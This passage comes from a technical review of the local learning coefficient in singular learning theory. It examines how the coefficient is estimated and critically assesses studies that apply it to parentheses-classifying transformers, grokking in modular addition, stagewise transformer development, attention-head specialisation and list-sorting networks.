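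On the loss w⁴, for example, each step multiplies w by 1 − 2ηnβw², apart from the noise and the weak pull towards the starting point. Once w² exceeds 1/(ηnβ), every step overshoots zero and lands further away than before, so the chain diverges. With Carroll and colleagues' values, η = 0.00005 and nβ = 30, this happens beyond a distance of about 26 from zero. A chain that starts at zero spends nearly all its time within a distance of 1 and is very unlikely to reach 26 in a few thousand steps. But it would get there eventually if it ran forever, so a guarantee about its long-run behaviour fails.

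Watanabe's theorem about the estimator assumes a bounded region of weights, but the usual pull towards w* sets no boundary, so the theorem does not fill this gap. Hitchcock and Hoogland would like a theorem about sampling that stays near the starting point. They consider it a central open question what determines the region a chain explores in practice.

### Compressibility as a check on larger models

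Nobody knows the exact LLC of a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compared their estimates for Pythia language models with how far they could compress those models. Suppose we round each of d weights to a grid with spacing h. If the volume of one grid cell, about h^d, may not exceed the volume of weights with excess loss below ε, then the volume law gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

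so a network with a higher LLC needs a finer grid. This is only a rough argument, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of the low-loss region.

For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within chosen ranges of checkpoints, this limit had a linear relation to the LLC estimate, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Other ways of disturbing the weights gave weaker results. When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave broadly the expected pattern, but adding noise of the same size to every weight gave a more complicated one, which they attribute to changes in the size of the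 weights during training.

The close fits are weaker evidence than they look, because the LLC estimate and the required precision both mostly rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the compression limit against the training step, and the curves looked much the same. Any quantity that rises steadily during training could have produced a similar fit. Comparing models at the same step, or finding a stage at which both quantities fall, would be more convincing.

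The sizes of the estimates do not fit the formula either. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. For an LLC of 500, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula predicts less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but even a two-level grid needs one bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues list such "unrealistic values" among the problems with current practice. The settings they used, γ = 300 and nβ = 30, may be partly responsible. With these settings, a direction with loss 0.1·h² contributes only about 0.01 to the estimate instead of 1/2, even in a long chain.

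### From linear networks to transformers

The results show that, in linear networks with up to 100 million weights, sampling can measure degeneracy that curvature does not reveal. At the all-zero weights in the 2 × 2 example, the Hessian is zero, so estimating the LLC as half the Hessian's rank would give 0, while the true value is 3/2. A good sampler can get such cases approximately right, so it is reasonable to try the same method on transformers.

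But linear networks have only some of the kinds of degeneracy that transformers may have. Their LLC is always half the number of conditions on the weights, whereas in general half that number is only an upper bound. The spare tanh unit, whose loss behaves like c²δ⁴, does not follow the linear pattern, and neither do the two-weight polynomial networks, for which SGLD did badly.

The benchmark also contains few of the weak directions that make estimation difficult in trained networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland limit how much their random matrices can stretch or shrink a signal, so a direction that gets through a layer changes in size by a factor of between about 0.37 and 2.7. This keeps the calculations stable but also separates the directions that matter from those that don't. Ji and colleagues found no such separation in Pythia-1B. The benchmark's nβ of about 72,000 is also over two thousand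 times the 30 that both Carroll and colleagues and Urdshals and colleagues used for transformers, so the accuracy of estimates on the benchmark does not carry over to their settings.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tried two of the samplers on single attention heads in a small four-layer transformer. The RMSProp version's estimates followed similar curves over training at different step sizes, but plain SGLD's did not. Because the true values for these heads are unknown, the test can't show whether the consistent estimates are also accurate.

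Researchers usually respond to these problems by keeping the settings fixed and interpreting only the changes in the estimate during training. This assumes, as Urdshals and colleagues state explicitly, that the effect of the settings does not distort comparisons between checkpoints. The benchmark gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because the samplers' errors there depended on how degenerate the weights were, and researchers expect degeneracy to change during training.

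## Comparing trained networks that give the same answers

LLC estimates with unknown errors could still be useful if they differ consistently between networks that use different algorithms. Testing this requires trained networks that give the same answers, and an independent way to tell which algorithm each one uses. A task about parentheses nearly provides both.

### Two rules for balanced parentheses

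In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of up to 40 parentheses. The networks had to accept half the training strings, which were correctly nested, like `(()())`, and reject the other half, which had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Li and colleagues withheld from training all strings with equal numbers of both but incorrect nesting, such as `))((`.

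Two rules fit these training data perfectly. The *Equal-Count* rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The *Nested* rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one.

All the networks reached an accuracy of at least 99% on new strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 of the withheld strings, which Equal-Count accepts and Nested rejects. Each network's score was the fraction it rejected, so a network that follows Nested perfectly scores 1 and one that follows Equal-Count perfectly scores 0. The scores formed two clusters, one near 0 and one high. Among networks with two or three layers, the rule a network followed depended partly on its random starting weights.

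A small third cluster of networks accepted a withheld string whenever it began with an opening parenthesis. These networks cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of strings. The rule would be a good test for the LLC because it has no visible effect on ordinary inputs. But it determined answers to the withheld strings only in networks with one layer and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the LLC study of this task used networks with two or three layers.

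### Finding strings that are hard for one rule

In that study, Wang and Murfet used 30 of the 270 networks. They wanted to change the training data to raise the LLC for one rule but not the other. At equal loss, Bayesian learning gives more weight to solutions with a lower LLC, so training should then be more likely to produce the other rule.

They looked for suitable strings by measuring *susceptibilities*, which describe how the weights sampled around a network would respond if one training example counted slightly more. The sampler records the average loss L(w) and the loss ℓₓ(w) on each string x at many nearby weights w. The susceptibility to x is

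χₓ = −Cov[L(w), ℓₓ(w) − L(w)]

where the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. One round of sampling therefore gives a value for every string, with no need to change the data and sample again. Wang and Murfet read a high value as a sign that more copies of x would raise the LLC.

They measured 1,024 training strings and compared the three networks with the highest scores on withheld strings (about 0.91 each) with the three lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0.000). The strings with the largest differences included two recognisable types:

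- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, like `(())))`. Their susceptibilities were higher in the Nested networks.
- "Almost equal" strings have totals that differ by two, and their paths spend at least as many steps below the starting height as above it, like `))(())`. Their susceptibilities were higher in the Equal-Count networks.

Wang and Murfet used some judgement in choosing the second type. Certain correctly nested strings had slightly more extreme values but were harder to interpret, so the researchers did not choose them.

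The original training set has 100,000 positive and 100,000 negative examples. For a new set called Almost Nested, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the negative examples with two copies of each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For a second new set, Almost Equal, they removed 67,100 negative examples and added four copies of each of 19,000 almost equal strings. Both rules reject all the added strings, so both still fit the new data perfectly.

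### One prediction held and one failed

Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 networks on all three datasets. These networks differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. The table also gives the results of a later step, in which they trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Dataset | LLC of Equal-Count networks | LLC of Nested networks | Mean score of 100 new networks on withheld strings |
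|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Hardly changed | Substantially higher | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | Somewhat lower | Much lower | 0.497 |

The prediction for Almost Nested held. A plausible explanation is that the path of an almost nested string drops below its starting height only at the last two symbols. A network that checks nesting has to detect this brief drop, which may require more precise weights.

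The prediction that the Almost Equal strings would raise the LLC of the Equal-Count networks failed. The LLC fell in both kinds of network, and fell most in the Nested ones. Wang and Murfet suggest that removing two thirds of the negative examples changed the data too much, because susceptibilities describe the response to infinitesimal changes.

Another, more basic reason may be that a susceptibility tracks the loss on the *original* data as the sampled weights shift, whereas the LLC on new data uses the new loss throughout. Suppose that moving the weights a distance h in one direction raises the average loss by c·h² and the loss on string x by a·h², with a larger than c. Giving x more weight in the data makes that direction steeper, so the samples stay closer to the trained network and their average loss on the original data falls, which makes the susceptibility negative. But a steeper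 direction contributes more to the LLC estimate, so the estimate on the new data rises. Susceptibilities can therefore help choose which strings to try, but confirming their effect requires measuring the LLC on the new data.

### Whether the LLC separated the networks

Wang and Murfet discuss how the LLCs changed between datasets and do not claim that the LLC on the original data separates the two kinds of network. The evidence for detection is that adding almost nested strings raised the LLC of Nested networks but hardly affected that of Equal-Count networks, although both kinds should reject those strings.

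This test was not blind, though, because Wang and Murfet chose the strings by comparing six networks whose rules they already knew, and five of those six were among the 15 they then measured. A more convincing test would be to measure new networks without knowing their rules, sort them by the change in their LLCs, and only then check the withheld strings.

The networks' outputs may also have differed in ways that accuracy does not measure. For example, a Nested network could reject an almost nested string with less confidence than an Equal-Count network. Wang and Murfet do not compare the networks' confidence on these strings, so the ordinary loss might have distinguished the networks just as well.

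The sampler's settings also make the estimates mostly reflect directions in which the loss rises steeply. With nβ = 100 and γ = 500, a direction with loss c·h² contributes half its true value when c = 2.5, and less when c is smaller. The estimates could therefore miss a difference between the two rules that lies in shallower directions.

For this task, a behavioural test needs far less computation. The two kinds of network agree only on the tested inputs, and a few strings like `))((` are enough to tell them apart. Each string takes one run of the network, while each LLC estimate took four chains of 5,000 steps. The LLC would be more useful if nobody knew which strings to try. But Wang and Murfet needed known examples of both kinds of network to find their informative strings, and they used the withheld strings to identify those examples.

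Li and colleagues had already predicted the rule from ordinary strings by another method. They looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, consistently single out either the positions where the path is below its starting height or all the other positions. Networks with such heads usually followed the Nested rule on withheld strings. When Li and colleagues disabled heads, they found that some types of head suppressed the rule instead of supporting it. An internal measurement can therefore predict a network's algorithm without identifying the parts that carry it out, and the same may be true of the LLC. A direct comparison would show whether the LLC adds anything to this simpler test.

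### Which rule new networks learn

On the original data, most of the 100 networks learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. When retrained on Almost Nested, all 100 learned Equal-Count. When retrained on Almost Equal, more of them learned Nested than on the original data. This was the intended effect, even though the LLC prediction had failed. The Nested networks' LLC had fallen further than the Equal-Count networks', so the relative change in LLC still favoured Nested.

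Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect of Almost Equal to how common almost equal strings already were. Of 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 met their criteria for almost equal and about 500 met those for almost nested.

In both cases, training moved towards the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. This is good evidence that the differences in LLC are related to what training produces, but not that they cause it. The added strings also change the gradient throughout training. For example, a half-formed nesting check that overlooks the end of a string will get almost nested strings wrong, and each mistake pushes the network away from that check. To separate the explanations, one could select strings by a simpler criterion, such as the errors of half-trained networks, and see whether those strings change the outcome as much.

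### Memorising and generalising in modular addition

When a network groks modular addition, it first memorises the training pairs and later generalises. It answers the training pairs correctly at both stages but unseen pairs correctly only at the second, so a simple test on unseen pairs reveals the change.

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob made an early attempt to measure the difference at a hackathon in October 2023. Their report, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimates the learning coefficient at about 8p for networks that had learned addition modulo p, twice the minimum they expected from theory. For comparison, they trained networks with the same architecture on a random operation, which has no rule and can only be memorised. Up to p = 25, the estimates for these networks grew roughly like 0.8p², the number of training pairs, apart from a constant offset.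 For p = 23, the two formulas give 184 and 423, ignoring the offset.

The difference is large, but the networks had learned different tables and so gave different answers. The result suggests that the LLC reflects how much a network has to store. It doesn't show that the LLC can distinguish two ways of computing the same table.

Another of their results comes closer to doing so. At p = 53, their networks learned between four and seven separate circuits for addition, each arranging the numbers around a circle in its own way. The networks' LLC estimates were all within about 10% of one another. Panickssery and Vaintrob explain this with a geometric picture similar to the loss w₁²w₂², whose minima form a cross and whose LLC is the same at the crossing as along either arm. Each circuit corresponds to its own set of near-perfect weights, and several such sets can meet at one point without changing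 the LLC. They expect this to hold only for a certain range of training settings. If a network with seven circuits counts as using a different algorithm from one with four, the LLC did not detect the difference.

### Following the LLC through the transition

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC through training in networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs. They trained the networks on 40% of the pairs for p = 53 and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The LLC, estimated from the training pairs alone, rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy climbed. Training accuracy barely moved during this time, so it did not reveal the change that the LLC registered.

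It is less clear whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) shows when generalisation begins. Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training and reported that it detected the transition. In the discussion below their post, one reader could not tell from the LLC curve when generalisation began, and suggested that falling training loss could explain the rise in the LLC.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the LLC with another internal measure on the same task, again with p = 53. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates internal activity into features, and calculates an effective number of features from how the activity is shared among them. This number dropped sharply when the network generalised, at about epoch 60, while the LLC declined smoothly throughout training. The feature count was therefore better for locating the transition.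 The two measures had a correlation of 0.908, but any two quantities that mostly fall during training will be strongly correlated.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the LLC helps predict how long the transition from memorising to generalising takes. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 memorised first and generalised later. The hypothesis, borrowed from chemistry, was that this time depends exponentially on the change in free energy, which includes the LLC. The fit was weak, and the fitted line sloped downwards, whereas the printed formula gives an upward slope if its temperature term is positive. Lakkapragada still considers the result consistent with the hypothesis.

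Lakkapragada computed LLCs before and after the transition only for networks that generalised, so the study has no control for testing whether the LLC can detect that transition. The LLC might also change in networks that keep memorising.

Memorisation does not always have the higher LLC. A footnote in the same paper reports an experiment on fitting sine waves in which a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a simple model that generalised. The two had different architectures, and the wide network had much more redundancy.

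### Formulas for the two solutions

Cullen and colleagues also derive LLC formulas for their networks. For a network with K hidden units, they place the LLC of the memorising solution between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, and give K(3p − 1)/2 as a reference value for the generalising solution.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising solution should have an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the generalising solution an LLC of about 80,900. These values imply a rise in LLC, whereas the observed LLC declined. The two values are not comparable, because the memorising formula lets only the output layer vary, while the generalising formula lets both layers vary. Much of the difference comes from which changes each formula allows, as with the chart ranks for modular addition.

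The generalising value is also too high for this task. It is half of 161,792, the supposed number of independent ways the network's outputs can change. But the task has only 2,809 possible input pairs with 53 outputs each, and these 148,877 output values can't change in more than 148,877 independent ways. The formula overestimates here because it assumes the inputs are varied enough to reveal every change in the function.

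Cullen and colleagues describe their formula as a generic reference value and note that the LLC is lower if the network effectively uses fewer distinct units. The LLC would fall below the whole memorising range only if the network effectively used at most 35 of its 1,024 units. Yet they found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of units, and concluded that wider networks are not just small solutions with spare units added. Their measurements therefore support a fall in the LLC during generalisation better than their formulas do.

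### How close these studies come to matching outputs

The late part of Cullen and colleagues' training runs is more relevant to hidden change. After training and validation accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling until it reached a plateau. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature, began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network's internal representation without changing its answers.

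This could be an internal change that behaviour does not reveal, but the evidence is incomplete. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest score, so the scores may have kept changing. Weight decay also changes the size of the weights, which can distort the LLC estimate. To support their explanation, Cullen and colleagues would need to compare the full outputs and examine the mechanism before and after the fall.

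None of these studies compares networks that have matching outputs but different known algorithms. Modular addition would be a good task for this, because the networks' outputs can be compared on every pair of input numbers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that trained networks use for it. Both place the numbers around a circle. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, and in the pizza algorithm it works from the midpoint between their positions. Which algorithm networks learn changes sharply as their width and attention strength vary.

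A researcher could train many networks of one architecture near that switching point and keep those with nearly identical scores on every pair. They could then estimate each network's LLC, preferably with the behavioural loss, without knowing which algorithm it uses.

Interpreting the result would still require deciding what counts as the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks differ only in low-level details and carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. On that view, an LLC difference between them would be a false alarm, though on the earlier view it would be a successful detection.

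## Tracking internal change while a transformer trains

Researchers can also use the LLC to compare a network with earlier versions of itself. Checkpoints from one training run share an architecture and a dataset, so they can be measured with the same loss and sampler settings. But the network's answers also change during training, so for each change in the LLC we have to ask what a behavioural test would have shown over the same steps.

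In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a revised version of their 2024 study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the LLC to divide training into stages. They estimate the LLC at many checkpoints, using the same random noise and batches in the sampler each time to make the results less jagged. They then fit a smooth curve to the estimates, calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and mark a stage boundary wherever the curve reaches a plateau. They look for what changed in the network during each stage only after setting these boundaries.

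The idea of using plateaus comes from Bayesian learning, where the posterior switches between solutions. Earlier work found that small autoencoders also switch suddenly in ordinary training. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger networks to change more gradually, with brief pauses near each solution.

A boundary is most clear-cut where the curve turns from rising to falling, or the reverse, because its slope must pass through zero there. If the curve only levels off between two rises or two falls, the slope may never reach zero, and the boundary exists only if the slope drops below a chosen tolerance. In the two networks below, four of the eight boundaries are turning points and the other four depend on the tolerance. The spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the use of a logarithmic scale also affect the result.

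### Ten stages in two transformers

The first network is a language model with about 3 million weights that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It has two layers of attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. The second is a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights. Each input sequence lists pairs of an input x and an output y, related by a hidden linear rule plus some noise. The rule is new in every sequence, so the network has to work it out from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. Learning from examples in the input, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

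The table gives the five stages of each network, LM1 to LM5 for the language model and LR1 to LR5 for the regression transformer.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in LLC | Change in test loss | Behaviour | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | Predicts from the current token alone | – |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | Predicts common sequences of three or four tokens | Begins to use the positions of tokens |
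| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | −0.18 | Slightly better predictions | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | −0.40 | Learns in context | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | −0.34 | No other significant change found | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | −0.32 | Predicts about zero, whatever the earlier pairs | – |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | −2.21 | Learns in context | Embeddings start to lose dimensions; some attention patterns become fixed |
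| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | −0.07 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs | Many weights in the final normalisation step go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | −0.05 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs | The collapse of normalisation weights spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | −0.029 | No other significant change found | No significant change found |

In LM3 and LM4, the language model forms an *induction circuit*. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. For example, once the name Dursley has appeared in a text, the circuit helps the network complete it the next time. The induction heads are in the second layer and depend on previous-token heads in the first, which attend to the token just before the current one.

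Hoogland and colleagues ran the model on sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly each of the two kinds of head attended to the position its role requires. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. In-context learning improved by this measure as the induction heads formed, so the completed circuit was detectable from the model's behaviour.

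Parts of the circuit began to form earlier, during LM2, when the second-layer heads that would become induction heads began to read from the directions that the future previous-token heads write to. This happened before Hoogland and colleagues could link any measurable change in the network's attention patterns or outputs to the circuit. But the LLC was already rising as the network learned common sequences, so its rise of 22.5 during this stage is not evidence that it detected these connections.

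LM3 had the smallest change in loss of the language model's five stages. The LLC also fell only slightly, but the stage appeared in all five training runs, each with a different random seed. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may have caused the fall, but leave the question to further study.

In LM5 the loss fell by almost twice as much as in LM3, while the LLC hardly changed. However, a nearly flat LLC curve does not rule out internal change. With the settings used for the language model, a direction with loss 0.1·h² contributes only about 0.02 to the estimate instead of 1/2, so the curve mostly reflects steeper directions.

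The result for a one-layer language model is harder to interpret. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, its predictions were closest to token-pair frequencies and it began to use token positions. In the one-layer model, though, this was the second boundary, because the LLC had already dropped between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the drop closely, so nobody knows whether it corresponds to a change of mechanism.

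### Large changes in the LLC with little change in loss

The regression transformer provides the better evidence of change that the loss barely reflects. During LR3 and LR4, its LLC fell by 56.4, undoing about a third of the earlier rise, while the loss fell by only 0.12, less than 5% of its total fall. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the fall in LLC. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimates with different random seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training, about a tenth of the 44.1 fall in LR4. The rise of 3.56 in LR5 is smaller than the standard deviation and could be noise.

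A suitable behavioural test would have revealed at least part of the change. As the network improved slightly on typical sequences, it got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. One clear decline on such inputs came between steps 75,000 and 130,000, mostly before LR4 began, whereas the LLC fell mostly during LR4. The LLC and behaviour therefore diverged most during LR4, although the network's outputs were still changing.

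Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the LLC falls partly because the normalisation weights collapse. Just before the output, the network rescales each of 64 internal dimensions by a normalisation weight, multiplies it by an output weight, and adds up the results. If either weight is zero, the prediction doesn't depend on that dimension, so earlier weights that affect the prediction only through it can vary freely. The network was trained without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), so no explicit penalty drove the collapse.

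The collapsed weights do not lower the exact LLC by themselves. A normalisation weight and its output weight affect the prediction only through their product, so together they contribute 1/2 whether or not the product is zero, as in the example w₁²w₂². But their contribution to the *estimate* can fall, because sampling at a finite temperature gives less than 1/2 when both weights are zero. Part of the measured drop could therefore come from the sampler's limited resolution. Hoogland and colleagues also note that their argument requires weights that are exactly zero, while trained weights only come close, and that they may have missed other causes of the fall.

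The fall also lacks a theoretical explanation. The usual Bayesian account describes moves to solutions with a lower loss and a higher LLC. If two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner would prefer the more degenerate one from the start, so it should not settle on the less degenerate one first and simplify later.

### How much the stage boundaries add

The loss curve also clearly shows two of the regression transformer's four boundaries, LR1 to LR2 and LR2 to LR3. The LLC was therefore most useful for this network late in training, when the loss had almost levelled off.

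Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with the trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalues. These curvature measures revealed only one of the regression transformer's four boundaries. From about step 20,000 they fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 they rose while the LLC was falling. This shows that the LLC estimates contain information that these measures lack. But the other three boundaries count as misses only if the boundaries inferred from the LLC are correct. The comparison also leaves out the Hessian's rank, which is more closely related to degeneracy than its largest eigenvalues are.

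Hoogland and colleagues trained each network five times, using a different random seed each time to vary the starting weights and the order of the data. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split into two further stages. All five regression transformers went through the same five stages with very little variation. The shape of the LLC curve is therefore reproducible, at least until late in training. The evidence linking the stages to particular internal changes is weaker, because it comes mainly from a detailed study of one run of each network.

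A transformer also changes in many ways as it trains, so a researcher who tracks enough measures will probably find a change in almost any long stretch of training. A stricter test would be to list structural changes in advance and check whether they fall closer to the LLC boundaries than to boundaries placed at random or taken from the loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence for the link between degeneracy and development suggestive, and they expect only large changes to appear as separate stages.

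### From a general to a specialised solution

Carroll and colleagues studied a transition that does change the network's answers. Their transformers also learn regression in context, but the hidden rules come from a fixed set of M. Two methods can solve this task. *Ridge regression* fits a rule to the pairs seen so far and works for new rules as well as familiar ones. The specialised method uses knowledge of the M rules and averages them, giving each rule the weight

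exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the rule's total squared error on the pairs seen so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. With the value they used, σ² = 0.125, a rule whose total error is larger by 1 counts about 55 times less. The specialised method is the most accurate one possible when the hidden rule is one of the M, but it does badly on new rules.

Transformers with M up to 128 ended up close to the specialised method, and those with M of 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. With M between 16 and 128, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their loss on new rules fell and later rose again, so a behavioural test on such rules revealed the transition.

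The change was also visible in the transformers' predictions on a familiar rule. Carroll and colleagues recorded every checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences generated by one rule that all the training sets shared, then reduced these predictions to the two directions in which the checkpoints varied most. Along these directions, transformers with a small M moved straight towards the specialised method, while those with an intermediate M first bent towards ridge regression.

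They used the LLC to explain why the general solution appears first and then disappears. Among fully trained transformers that had specialised, the estimated LLC rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the detour began. The difference in loss between the two methods also shrank as M grew. This fits Watanabe's free energy formula, which can favour a simpler but less accurate solution early on and a more complex, more accurate one later.

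These estimates compare finished networks trained with different values of M, so they show how the two solutions differ but do not track one network as it moves from the first to the second. Carroll and colleagues add that the solutions networks pass near during training may differ from those that other networks reach at the end. Two results also fit the explanation poorly. The LLC of the specialised transformers stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which may mean that the networks only partly implemented the specialised method. The Bayesian account also predicts that transformers will always leave ridge regression eventually, but those with a large M never did.

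Specialisation came with a higher LLC here, whereas in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer the LLC fell as the network specialised. But specialisation was a different change in each case. Carroll and colleagues' networks adapted to particular rules, which requires storing information about them. Hoogland and colleagues' network was given a new rule for every sequence and adapted to the typical size of its inputs.

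### Measuring one part of the network

A change in the LLC of a whole network does not show where in the network the change happened. Wang and colleagues introduced refined LLCs that help locate it. The weight-refined LLC is defined like the ordinary one, except that only a chosen set of weights may vary, such as those of one attention head. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen distribution of inputs, and researchers can combine the two. The estimator is the usual one, except that the sampler changes only the chosen weights and uses the chosen data.

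The small linear network from earlier, with loss a²(b₁² + b₂²), shows how the weight-refined LLC can locate a difference. When the first layer is off, with a = 0 and b = (1, 0), the weight-refined LLC is 1/2 for the first layer and 0 for the second, because b has no effect while a stays at zero. When the second layer is off, with a = 1 and b = (0, 0), the values are 0 and 1. In both cases, changing the weights of a single layer raises the loss only if that layer is the one that is off.

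The refined LLCs of the parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)², each weight has a refined LLC of 1/2, and so do the two weights together. For the loss w₁²w₂² at the origin, each weight has a refined LLC of 0 because the other is fixed at zero, but the two together have an LLC of 1/2. A refined LLC can therefore miss a constraint that appears only when several parts vary at once.

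### Attention heads with different histories

Wang and colleagues estimated a weight-refined LLC for each of the 16 attention heads in the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The curves were similar early in training and later separated.

To test whether the differences were meaningful, Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into types without using the LLC. Previous-token and current-token heads consistently attend to the token they are named after, and induction heads complete repeated patterns. The researchers called the rest multigram heads, because disabling them mostly harmed the prediction of *multigrams*, common combinations of tokens that may have gaps between them. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the LLC curves by shape, the groups matched these types.

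In the second layer, heads with a higher final refined LLC tended to have memorised more multigrams, while heads with a lower one performed tasks that a short rule can describe, such as induction or matching brackets. This supports reading the refined LLC as a measure of how much information a head stores. The evidence is limited because the main analysis covers 16 heads in one network, and heads were classed as multigram heads partly because they fit no other type.

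At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost equal refined LLCs on the network's ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head was more specialised for patterns common in code, and tested this by disabling each head in turn and seeing which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, these involved more punctuation and special characters than for the other head.

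This is one of the better results for the LLC as a guide to internal structure, because the measurement led to a prediction that a different method then supported. That check depended on judging examples by eye, however. The result concerned a difference between two parts of one network, which the intact network's answers cannot reveal. Disabling the heads did reveal it, so the refined LLC's advantage was in suggesting where to look.

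### Finding the multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to look for cooperation between the two layers. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn simple multigrams but cannot combine heads from different layers, and used its outputs as the data for the refined LLCs. A head's refined LLC on these data should reflect how much information about simple multigrams the head stores.

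The estimates on these data were similar to those on ordinary text early in training, but the two began to diverge around LM3. The estimates for the first layer's multigram heads fell especially far relative to those on ordinary text. This was surprising because disabling these heads harmed multigram prediction throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads were losing some simple multigrams and starting to supply information to the second layer.

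Three further experiments supported this explanation:

- At step 8,500, disabling one of the first-layer heads harmed one set of multigrams. By the end of training, disabling it mainly harmed bracket matching, which was also the speciality of a second-layer head.
- Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only where that second-layer head reads it. From about the time they had predicted, this raised the loss on the closing marks when a quotation was nested inside brackets. On brackets that were not nested, it had only a small effect by the end of training.
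- During LM4, the second-layer multigram heads began to read more from the directions that the first-layer multigram heads write to, while the induction heads began to read less from them.

Wang and colleagues call this cooperation the *multigram circuit*. The experiments that intervene on the network are stronger evidence for the circuit than the LLC curves, which may fall for several reasons. These experiments also show that behaviour changed, because the circuit helps the network match nested brackets. Someone who tested nested brackets throughout training could have noticed the improvement, but would first have needed a reason to choose that test.

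The same work suggests that more changed during LM5 than first appeared. Wang and colleagues found examples of multigrams that had moved from the first layer to the second between step 8,500 and the end of training. Most of those steps fall in LM5, when the LLC of the whole network rose by only 1.77. Changes in different heads may partly cancel in the overall estimate, or be too small to detect in it.

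### When specialising heads lower the LLC

In the language model, the overall LLC rose while the induction heads formed. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) reports a case in which the LLC fell as heads specialised. The paper's main network has one layer with two attention heads. It takes a list of ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and outputs them in increasing order. At each step, the heads select the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last output, and copy it.

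The network learned to sort in roughly the first hundred steps, while its LLC rose rapidly. Both heads then copied overlapping ranges of numbers, and the loss and the LLC stayed fairly constant. Later the heads divided the ranges between them, and the LLC fell. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* (2024), a forum post, reports a similar pattern in an algorithmic transformer, whose LLC decreased as it learned more structured solutions.

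Urdshals and Urdshals confirmed the division directly from the network's weights. They multiplied certain weight matrices to get a table of how strongly each head copies each number. In these tables, the two heads' ranges first overlapped and then separated. They also tracked the sum of the ranks of the heads' attention and copying matrices, which starts at 192 for two heads. This sum began to drop as the ranges separated, so a second complexity measure also pointed to a simpler arrangement.

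The heads' roles depended on the training data. In ordinary lists, neighbouring numbers in the sorted order are about 4.7 apart on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the network on lists with an average gap of about 2.2, the heads again began to divide the numbers between them, but one head gradually switched to suppressing copying. They regard this arrangement, too, as simpler than two heads with overlapping ranges.

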